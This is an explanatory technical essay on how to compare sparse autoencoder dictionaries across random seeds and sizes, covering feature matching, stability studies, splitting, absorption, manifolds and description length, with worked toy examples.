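Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries when only the random seed changes, even if both reconstruct the activations about equally well. The dictionaries might contain the same features in a different order, which makes no difference. They might also divide the same space along different axes, or contain different features altogether. No single similarity score distinguishes these three cases, so a comparison needs several steps.

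### Steps for two SAEs of equal size

An SAE has two directions for each feature. The decoder direction is the feature's entry in the dictionary, and the encoder direction determines how active the feature is. Most comparisons start with the decoder directions.

1. Scale every dictionary direction to length 1. The dot product of two directions is then their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
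2. Match the features. Best matching pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, so several features may share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each feature its own partner and makes the total similarity as high as possible.
3. Count the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold, then repeat the count at other thresholds.
4. Compare the spans of the features, especially of those without a match.
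5. Check whether matched features are active on the same inputs, and whether ablating them has the same effect on the network's output.
6. Repeat the comparison on a network of the same design with random weights.

The fifth step is necessary because two features can write the same direction on different inputs.

### Three axes, one match

Suppose one dictionary contains the three standard axes, and another contains (1, 1, 1)/√3, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6. All six directions have length 1, and their cosine similarities are as follows.

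| | (1, 1, 1)/√3 | (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (1, 1, −2)/√6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 | **0.71** | 0.41 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.58 | −0.71 | 0.41 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.58 | 0 | −0.82 |

At a threshold of 0.7, only (1, 0, 0) has a match, so the dictionaries share one feature in three. At 0.75 they share none. At 0.55, all three axes have a match under best matching, but only two do under one-to-one matching, because (0, 1, 0) must then be paired with (1, 1, −2)/√6.

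The sign also matters, because SAE activations are normally zero or positive, so opposite directions are different features. Some published scores ignore the sign, however. At a threshold of 0.7, ignoring it would give all three axes a partner under best matching and two of them under one-to-one matching.

The two dictionaries have the same span, because any three perpendicular directions span three-dimensional space. For example, the activation (3, 1, 2) is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1). It is also (2, 2, 2) + (1, −1, 0), which uses only the first two entries of the other dictionary. Both descriptions are exact, but the first has three active features and the second has two.

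Ablation shows that even the two matched features correspond poorly. Removing the (1, 0, 0) term from (3, 1, 2) leaves (0, 1, 2), while removing its partner's term leaves (2, 2, 2). If a later component adds the three coordinates, the first ablation lowers its result from 6 to 3, while the second leaves it at 6.

Identical spans don't even guarantee that both SAEs can reconstruct the same activations. Writing (0, 1, 0) with the second dictionary requires −0.71 times (1, −1, 0)/√2, and an SAE whose activations can't be negative has no way to produce that term. (This ignores the constant vector that most SAEs add to their output.)

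### How many features return with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched features one-to-one across SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

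By this definition, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Larger SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their features, as did SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap.

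The type of SAE also affected the overlap. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs, which penalise the sum of the activations, than between TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features for each input. Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, also overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies found that over 90% of features were shared on GPT-2, but they used ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries.

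The training objective also affects whether SAEs trained with different seeds learn similar features. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), ReLU SAEs trained to reconstruct GPT-2's activations did, but those trained only to preserve the model's output learned quite different features. Evidently, many dictionaries can support nearly the same output. When the output-trained SAEs were also trained to reproduce the activations of later layers, their features were similar across seeds again.

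A comparison of two runs can't distinguish a feature that appears half the time from one that almost never appears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream after layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to that feature's direction was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

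They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They also compare several types of SAE, measuring reconstruction by explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces). BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several limits at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

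| SAE type | Active features per input | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
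| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct the activations less well, which Gerasimov and colleagues describe as a trade-off. The trade-off isn't strict, because a JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features reconstructs the activations as well as a TopK SAE with 80 and has less than a third as many unstable features.

Longer training reduced the unstable share of the TopK SAEs, but the share levelled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual training length in these experiments. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, since another set of results for the same layer and dictionary size has 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable instead of 9.8% and 52.2%.

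The share of unstable features also varies greatly between models and layers. With 16,384 features, it was 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B. Quadrupling the dictionary size cut the share to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The claim that SAE features are unstable is therefore too general to be useful without the model, layer and settings.

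### Why 30% and 8% don't conflict

Only 30% of features are shared, yet just 8% are unstable, because a feature counts as shared if it has a partner in a given other run, but as unstable only if it has a partner in hardly any run. Suppose five of a dictionary's ten features return in every run, four return in half the runs and one never returns. The dictionary will share seven features with another run on average, although only five are stable and only one is unstable.

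The nearest equivalent to the 30% is the average reappearance rate of 75%, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 30% is for an MLP in Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of 131,000 features, while the 75% is for the residual stream of GPT-2 and a dictionary an eighth of the size. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the decoder directions. The choice between best and one-to-one matching probably explains little of the gap, since in both studies it hardly changed which features had a match.

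Paulo and Belrose found 35% of features in only one of nine runs, but this isn't the share of features that are unstable. A feature that returns in 10% of runs has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of being absent from the other eight runs and so being counted as found in only one. With 95 other runs, the same feature would probably be above the 5% cutoff for unstable features.

Average similarity is a third kind of measure. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses one-to-one matching and reports the mean absolute cosine of the pairs. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80, which is an average over pairs and not the share of features that matched. A score of 0.69, for example, could mean that every pair had a cosine of 0.69, so that none would pass a threshold of 0.7, or that 69% of the pairs were identical and the rest perpendicular, so that 69% would pass.

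Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, the opposite of the other two studies. One reason may be that their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features, which were poorly matched and lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that keeps features from going unused. Which type is most stable may therefore depend on how well researchers handle rarely used features.

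### What the unstable features do

In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the rarest features had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Frequency can't fully explain which features are stable, because Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched features that were more active than features present in all nine runs.

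Unstable features also respond to different things than stable ones do. Gerasimov and colleagues used a language model to explain what activates each feature. Among the explanations that predicted activity well, 38.9% of those for unstable features contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% of those for stable features. A typical unstable feature responded to "Tro" at the start of a word, while a typical stable feature responded to the phrase "no longer".

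To test how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen stable features from the SAE's reconstruction in one test and four times as many randomly chosen unstable ones in another, to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the stable features reduced explained variance much more. It also damaged GPT-2's next-token predictions much more when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

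Much of the disagreement between seeds therefore concerns features that contribute little to ordinary predictions. This is less reassuring when looking for a rare behaviour, because a feature can have a large effect on a few prompts and almost none on average. Some features without a close counterpart under another seed are also easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose describe one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation was 86.5% accurate at identifying activating text, but the feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

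### What shared spans can and cannot show

An unstable feature might be noise, or it might be one of many possible axes for a space that every SAE finds. To find out which, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the spaces that the unstable features occupy in different runs.

They first measured the effective rank of each set of features. If the singular values of the matrix of directions, divided by their sum, are p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective rank is

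exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …).

A set spread evenly over r perpendicular directions has an effective rank of r. The unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream, compared with about 620, or about 80%, for stable sets of the same size.

Gerasimov and colleagues then took the main directions of one run's unstable features and measured how much of another run's unstable features those directions captured. The share was close to what the second run's own main directions captured. The researchers conclude that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region but divide it along different axes.

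Large spans overlap by chance. A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures r/d of a vector's squared length on average, so the span of 450 random directions in a 768-dimensional space would capture about 59%. An overlap is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this chance level. Comparing the spans of whole dictionaries is pointless, because 16,384 directions will nearly always span all 768 dimensions.

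Gerasimov and colleagues found better evidence for a shared region by training a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions. It worked almost as well on a different run as on the run it was trained on, with an F1 score of about 0.7. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Calling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable features from different runs therefore have something in common, even if they don't match one by one.

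Two dictionaries with the same span can still differ in which features are active on a given input, as the example of (3, 1, 2) showed. The choice of axes within the span therefore matters when someone removes a single feature or reports that a particular feature caused an output.

### A plane that has no fixed axes

To check that a shared region can produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane (a rank-2 set). Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly with every seed, but features from the plane reappeared in only about 25% of other runs.

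When many feature directions lie in the same plane, different combinations of features can produce the same activation. For example, two directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart add up to a third direction of length 1, halfway between them. An activation that contains the first two features can therefore be identical to one that contains only the third, and the SAE's input doesn't determine which description is right.

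The low reappearance rate is harder to explain by different axes alone. In a plane, a cosine of at least 0.7 means an angle of at most about 46 degrees, so one random direction has a 25% chance of matching a given one. If each SAE placed 20 random directions in the plane, over 99% of them would have a match in another run. The SAEs must therefore have placed very few features in the plane, or learned features that lie partly outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that shared regions explain every unstable feature in a real model, and results from the artificial model suggest that something else may contribute even when such a region exists.

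### Controls with random weights and random dictionaries

The same group also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of cosine thresholds, most of their features were unstable, whereas the SAEs for the trained model kept many stable features. That stability therefore reflects something GPT-2 learned, not just the design of the network or the SAE. Language models could still write explanations that scored well for features of the random network, so a convincing explanation of a feature is poor evidence that the feature is stable.

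A random dictionary provides another baseline. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a direction among 16,384 random ones typically has a cosine of about 0.14, so a threshold of 0.7 excludes nearly all chance matches. In three dimensions, a random direction has a 15% chance of reaching a cosine of 0.7 with any given axis. This baseline is more important for interpreting average similarity than for interpreting a count of matches above a high threshold. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries is still within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries.

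Two SAEs can also agree more because they were initialized from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect this is why another group was able to match Gemma Scope features across layers. It is worth checking whether published SAEs share a seed before comparing them.

### Making dictionaries more stable

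One remedy is to restrict the directions an SAE can learn. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of data points. In practice, the method summarises the data with 32,000 cluster centres and lets entries differ slightly from weighted averages of those centres. On the vision model DINOv2, this raised the mean cosine similarity between matched features from 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.93, while explained variance stayed at about 89%.

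Part of the improvement may come from how training starts. In Fel and colleagues' code outline, each dictionary entry begins at one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same list of centres begin with the same dictionary. Repeating the experiment with new clusters or a shuffled list for each run would show how much this matters. It is also unclear whether the method works for language models, because Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with it on text.

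Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs without restricting their directions in advance, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the resulting SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and performed about as well on standard SAE benchmarks. A stable dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well, but building one this way requires several SAEs. The brief training also made some of the chosen features less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

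Song and colleagues want the field to treat consistency between runs as a target and to report it as routinely as reconstruction. They argue that if features change with the seed, researchers have to reinterpret them after every run, and circuits built from them are hard to check. Paulo and Belrose conclude more modestly that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. The two positions are compatible, because a practical way to divide up the activations is more useful if other people can reproduce it.

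### Whether a stable dictionary is the model's own

A method that always returned the standard axes would be perfectly stable without examining the network. Runs of less extreme methods can also agree because they share an assumption. If every run is biased towards directions near cluster centres, the runs may return the same directions whether or not later layers use them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, later version, 2026) advocates consistency but says that it is no substitute for faithfulness, since a consistent dictionary can still give plausible but false explanations.

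Instability doesn't prove a dictionary is wrong, either. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data made from only 80. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but the average between dictionaries from different runs was only 0.77. The comparison with the true features uses only the 80 best matches, while the comparison between runs includes all 160 learned features. The runs could therefore agree well on the true features and differ mostly in the spare ones.

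There is some evidence that restricting a dictionary's directions can bring them closer to those a model uses. An image classifier's final layer has a direction for each class, and Fel and colleagues measured how close the nearest dictionary entry was to each one. With about 32,000 entries, the average cosine for a vision transformer was 0.29 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.50 for an archetypal SAE, which restricts its directions. This is better evidence than stability because the classifier is known to use the class directions. The middle layers of a language model have no such list of directions, so researchers have to intervene on the features and check whether later components respond as the explanation predicts.

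## Work out why feature counts disagree

The dictionaries compared so far had equal sizes, but one SAE may have 1,000 features and another 30,000. We can't say which is closer to the true number until we specify what counts as one feature, how many features may be active at once and how much error is acceptable.

### One circle, six counts

Suppose a network represents the time of the week as a point on a circle of radius 1 in a plane of its activation space. A single angle θ describes each point. The activation is (cos θ, sin θ), so two directions also describe it if their coefficients can be negative. SAE activations normally can't be negative, so an SAE needs three directions, for instance at 0°, 120° and 240°. Every point lies on one of these directions or between two of them, so it needs at most two. The point at 60° is 1 × the first direction + 1 × the second, and the point at 30° is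 1.15 × the first + 0.58 × the second.

These three descriptions are exact. If only one direction may be active at a time, no finite number of directions is enough, but a larger number comes closer. Take m evenly spaced directions and describe each point by the nearest one. If the angle between them is δ, the best reconstruction has length cos δ and captures cos² δ of the point's squared length. Since cos² δ = (1 + cos 2δ)/2 and δ ranges evenly from −π/m to π/m, the average is

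1/2 + (m/4π) sin(2π/m).

The circle is centred on zero, so this is also the share of variance captured. For m = 7 directions, the share is 0.5 + 0.557 × 0.782, or about 93.6%. For 14 it is 98.3%, and for 28 it is 99.6%.

| What one counts | Active at once | Variance missed | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles | 1 | none | 1 |
| Directions with coefficients of either sign | 2 | none | 2 |
| Directions without negative coefficients | 2 | none | 3 |
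| Directions without negative coefficients | 1 | 6.4% | 7 |
| Directions without negative coefficients | 1 | 1.7% | 14 |
| Directions without negative coefficients | 1 | 0.4% | 28 |

Doubling the number of directions cuts the error to about a quarter. Someone who accepts an error of 1% needs 19 directions, and someone who accepts 0.1% needs 58. The sign rule affects the lower rows too. If coefficients can be negative, one direction can replace two opposite ones, so seven directions capture 98.3% instead of 93.6%. The count also depends on the data. If the inputs occupied only seven points on the circle, one for each day, seven directions with one active would be exact.

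All six descriptions put the circle in the same plane and arrange the inputs in the same order around it, although those with one active direction distinguish nearby points less clearly. The starting point and the direction around the circle are conventions, like the choice of axes within the plane.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often divides one feature of a smaller dictionary into several, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that respond to the first letter of a token. In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with an upper-case "L". They detect splits by training a probe limited to k features, then allowing it one more. If the extra feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, it probably carries part of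 the concept. A second feature helped noticeably for L but hardly at all for N. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs. Chanin and colleagues consider them fairly harmless because both parts are easy to find.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for the specific word "short", so that a network represents "sand" as (1, 0) and "short" as (1, 1). A dictionary with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs both to represent "short", whereas a dictionary with (1, 0) and (1, 1) needs only one feature for each word, so training for sparsity favours the second. Its (1, 0) feature looks like "starts with S" but is inactive on "short", because the more specific feature has absorbed its contribution. Both dictionaries have two features, but the number that carry "starts with S" is one in the first and two in the second, and it would rise again for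 every other S-word with its own feature.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. The main "starts with S" feature has an F1 score of 0.81 but is inactive on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. The direction of the "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it writes a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it lowered the score of the right letter far more than ablating any other feature did. When they removed the S component from the feature before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

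A token therefore shows absorption when a probe classifies it correctly, all the usual features are inactive on it, and ablating some other feature has the largest effect. That other feature must also have a cosine of more than 0.025 with the probe. This threshold is lenient, because activation vectors in this model have 2,304 entries and about one random direction in nine would pass, so the test depends mostly on the ablation result. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, and more so in wider and sparser ones. They attribute it to hierarchy among features. On artificial data, an SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorbed one once another occurred only together with it.

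### Composition and tiling

Sparsity can also favour features that combine simpler ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape with two active, such as "blue" and "square". Nine features, one for each combination, can describe it with only one active, but they add no information. With ten colours and ten shapes, the counts would be 20 and 100.

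*Tree SAE* (2026) looks for composition by finding each feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature in the same SAE and averaging the results. If the six colour and shape directions are perpendicular, their average is 0. The nine combined features average 0.5, because pairs such as "blue square" and "blue circle" share one of their two components. But the average can also be high without composition. Neighbours among the 28 directions round the circle have a cosine of 0.97, and none of them is a composition. Showing that a feature's direction is close to a sum of directions from a smaller dictionary is better evidence of composition.

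Tiling divides a curved concept into short stretches, as the sets of 7, 14 and 28 directions do. A larger dictionary can always divide a circle more finely because a circle has no natural place to cut, whereas "starts with L" splits naturally into upper and lower case. As the input moves along the concept, each tiled feature's activation rises, then falls as its neighbour's starts to rise. Bhalla and colleagues found this pattern in features that represent years in SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Some features tracked the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

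### How much of a larger dictionary is new

Leask and colleagues developed stitching, a way of moving features between SAEs of different sizes. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features each, and two for Gemma 2 2B. For GPT-2, they call a feature of the larger SAE novel if its cosine with every feature of the smaller one is below 0.7. Adding a novel feature to the smaller SAE usually reduces its error. Adding a feature that isn't novel usually increases the error, because the SAE's reconstruction then includes the same information twice. Leask and colleagues therefore swap these features with their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

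Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 features of the smallest. If the remaining 879 replace all 768 old features, then 657 of the 768 extra features cover new material and 111 describe old material more finely. One new feature responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities of only about 0.3. On inputs where this feature is active, the smaller SAE's mean squared error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE, so the smaller SAE lacks something that the larger one has.

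But the threshold of 0.7 can't reliably distinguish features that add new information from those that combine existing ones. "Blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with "blue", so it barely counts as old. A feature that combines three perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though the smaller dictionary can already represent it. The change in error after stitching is a better guide.

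The other method trains a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions in a dictionary instead of on activations. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 entries on a dictionary of 49,152 features. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein, for example, into a combination of entries that included science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. The meta-SAE used about four entries per direction and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Four entries picked from 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5%. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, then read descriptions of the entries used for a feature and tried to pick that feature out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

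Many features in a large dictionary are thus partly made up of more basic ones, but the unexplained 45% may include something specific to each feature. Leask and colleagues chose the figure of 2,304, so it isn't a count of the basic features. They conclude that no dictionary size is likely to give a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task. The evidence comes from two fairly small models and doesn't include the largest SAEs.

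### Curved concepts in real dictionaries

Bhalla and colleagues use the word manifold for the curved shape that a concept such as colour or time forms in the activations. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small, fixed group of features reconstructs the whole shape, with no more features than the shape has dimensions. In shattering, each feature covers its own part of the shape, and few are active together. In dilution, many features overlap, and several redundant ones are active at each point.

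By this count, a circle takes two features, but the table above gives three when coefficients can't be negative. The difference comes from the constant vector that most SAEs add to their output. If that vector is (−1, −1), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) with coefficients 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ give the circle, and neither coefficient is ever negative. This works only if the concept is present in every input, because the SAE adds the constant even when the concept is absent.

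To see when each case arises, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Each activation had 128 dimensions and combined four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features and varied how many were active at once. The SAEs shattered the shapes when few features were active, captured them when more were, and diluted them when many were. Capture was best at about four active features, which is surprisingly low because four of these shapes together occupy about ten dimensions on average. The groups of features that belonged to one shape were clearest with 8 to 16 active, which is closer to those ten dimensions.

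In Llama 3.1 8B, the team trained five types of SAE on the residual stream at layer 19. They first confirmed that the model uses some of these curves. For example, gradually moving an activation from the typical point for one day to the typical point for the next smoothly changed the probabilities of the day names. They then tried to reconstruct each concept from a limited number of SAE features. On average, the variance explained kept rising as they allowed more features, well beyond the number of dimensions the concept occupies, so the SAEs were diluting the concepts instead of capturing them.

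Cosine similarity is a poor way to reunite the features of one concept. Two perpendicular axes of a circle have a cosine of 0. Neighbours among seven evenly spaced directions have a cosine of 0.62, so at a threshold of 0.7 they would look like seven unrelated features. Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which features are active together. They write sᵢ = 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, then fit an Ising model, a formula from physics for variables that influence each other in pairs:

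p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. The numbers hᵢ account for how often each feature is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together, and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Mostly positive couplings within a group suggest capture, mostly negative ones suggest shattering, and a mixture suggests dilution. The size of the group matters as well as the signs. On points from the circle, the three directions at 120° are never all active together. Their couplings would be negative even though three features describe the circle exactly.

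The test in Llama used only three features each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is, but cosine similarity did not. In a full SAE, without any labels, the Ising method also found groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups. Another of their results suggests that it is worth using. Individual features matched poorly across different SAEs, but the features for a given concept arranged its points in much the same way.

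### Where the extra entries go

If an SAE can always divide a curve into finer pieces, common curved concepts might take up most of a large dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models this as dividing N dictionary entries among concepts. Concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the SAE's loss on that concept when it has nᵢ entries. The best allocation minimises the sum of pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ). If each concept is a single direction, one entry is enough for it, and the N entries go to the N most common concepts. The size of the dictionary equals the number of concepts found only in this case.

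Suppose a circle is present in 10% of inputs and the SAE represents it with 14 directions, one active at a time. Adding another 14 would reduce the missed variance from 1.66% to 0.42%. Averaged over all inputs, this is a gain of 0.00124, or about 0.00009 per new entry. Using an entry for a new concept with a single direction of length 1 gives a gain equal to that concept's frequency. Ignoring any penalty for extra active features, the SAE therefore gains more by adding directions to the circle than by learning concepts that each appear in fewer than about 1 in 11,000 inputs.

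Michaud and colleagues also model how the number of concepts found grows with dictionary size N. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each concept falls as n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many concepts. A single curved concept can be enough to cause this slower growth. In a simulation where only the most common concept was curved, an SAE with 100 million entries found just 3 million concepts.

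Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. SAEs trained on points from hollow spheres in several dimensions kept improving as their dictionaries grew to thousands of entries. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which Michaud and colleagues think is more realistic, the improvement stopped at about two entries per dimension, one for the positive direction and one for the negative. Fine tiling should produce many features with nearly identical neighbours, but they found few such features in the Gemma Scope SAEs. The dilution in Llama doesn't contradict this, because a concept can use several times as many features as it needs and still take up little of a dictionary with 32,768 entries.

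Some entries describe nothing. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports how many features are live, meaning active at least once on test data. For JumpReLU SAEs with about 20 features active per input, 62.2% were live with 4,096 entries and 22.0% with 65,536. That is about 2,500 live features in the smaller SAE and 14,400 in the larger, so 16 times as many entries gave less than six times as many live features. A TopK SAE of the larger size had about 59,000 live features. The number of live features also depends on the amount of test data, because a rare feature may not have had a chance to activate.

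Duplicates also inflate the count. In dictionaries of about 3,000 entries for Pythia-160M, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) counts an average of 15 duplicated entries for TopK SAEs, 247 for ReLU SAEs and 874 for MP-SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time. The MP-SAEs also reconstructed the activations best, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has few duplicates.

A result can still be independent of the feature count. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) ranks script, wording, language and meaning by their influence on SAE features. For Gemma 3 27B, the results were nearly identical with a dictionary 16 times as wide.

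### Compare description lengths

Instead of counting features, one can count the bits needed to describe the activations to a given accuracy. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes judging SAEs this way, based on the principle of minimum description length. The total includes the dictionary once, and the active features and their strengths for every input.

For each input, naming one of 28 directions round the circle takes log₂ 28, or 4.8 bits. Sending the angle rounded to the nearest of 28 values takes the same number of bits, and gives the same reconstruction if every direction has a coefficient of 1. The two descriptions differ in the size of their dictionaries, because the angle needs only two vectors to specify its plane, while the other description needs 28.

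For the coloured shapes, choosing one colour and one shape takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits, the same as choosing one of nine combinations (log₂ 9). The six separate features give a shorter total description because their dictionary is shorter. But if blue things were always square, red things always round and green things always triangular, three combined features would be enough and would give the shorter description. Composition is therefore not always a fault of the SAE. Similarly, splitting a feature shortens the description only if it saves more bits across the inputs than the extra dictionary entry adds.

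Description length depends on the precision and the coding scheme, so a comparison has to hold both fixed. A shorter description, like simplicity in general, can be a reason to prefer one of two equivalent dictionaries, but it can't show that they are equivalent.

### Rewrite each dictionary from the other

Two dictionaries describe the same result if we can rewrite each from the other without losing anything that the explanation uses. There are three things to check:

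1. Find a fixed rule that converts the first dictionary's activations into the second's, and another for the reverse. One rule that needs no training is to reconstruct the activation with one SAE and run the other SAE's encoder on it.
2. On new inputs, check that the converted features give the same reconstruction within a stated tolerance.
3. Take an intervention on one dictionary's features and find the change to the other's features that alters the activation in the same way. Run both and compare the network's outputs.

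The second check can't distinguish two SAEs that reconstruct perfectly, because each retains the whole activation. The matched interventions are then the real test.

In the coloured-shapes example, the two dictionaries are equivalent for claims about changing a colour but not for claims about removing it. Turning a blue square red means switching off "blue" and switching on "red" in the dictionary of six, or replacing "blue square" with "red square" in the dictionary of nine. Both edits change the activation in the same way, so they have the same effect on the network's output. But deleting "blue" and leaving "square" is possible only with the dictionary of six. No setting of the nine combined features produces "square" alone, because each one adds as much colour as shape.

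The absorption example fails for a similar reason. We can convert the features exactly in both directions, but deleting "starts with S" from "short" leaves (0, 1), which the features (1, 0) and (1, 1) can produce only if the first has a coefficient of −1. Switching off the apparent "starts with S" feature would leave "short" unchanged.

The exact descriptions of the circle agree about any intervention that moves a point round it, but not about switching off single features. For the point at 30°, removing the first of the three non-negative directions leaves 0.58 times the second direction, which is a point inside the circle. The two signed directions can still describe that point, but an angle alone can't.

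Sometimes the conversion works in only one direction. If the larger dictionary has a feature for "make sure" and nothing in the smaller dictionary carries that information, no rule can reconstruct the feature from the smaller one. The larger dictionary then contains an additional result rather than a longer description of the same one. A smaller dictionary can also merge inputs that the larger one distinguishes. For example, with seven directions round the circle and one active, points 20° to either side of a direction are both represented as 0.94 times that direction, but with 28 directions they activate different features. Similarly, we can calculate "starts with L" from separate features for "l" and "L", but we can't recover the case from a single feature that responds equally to both.

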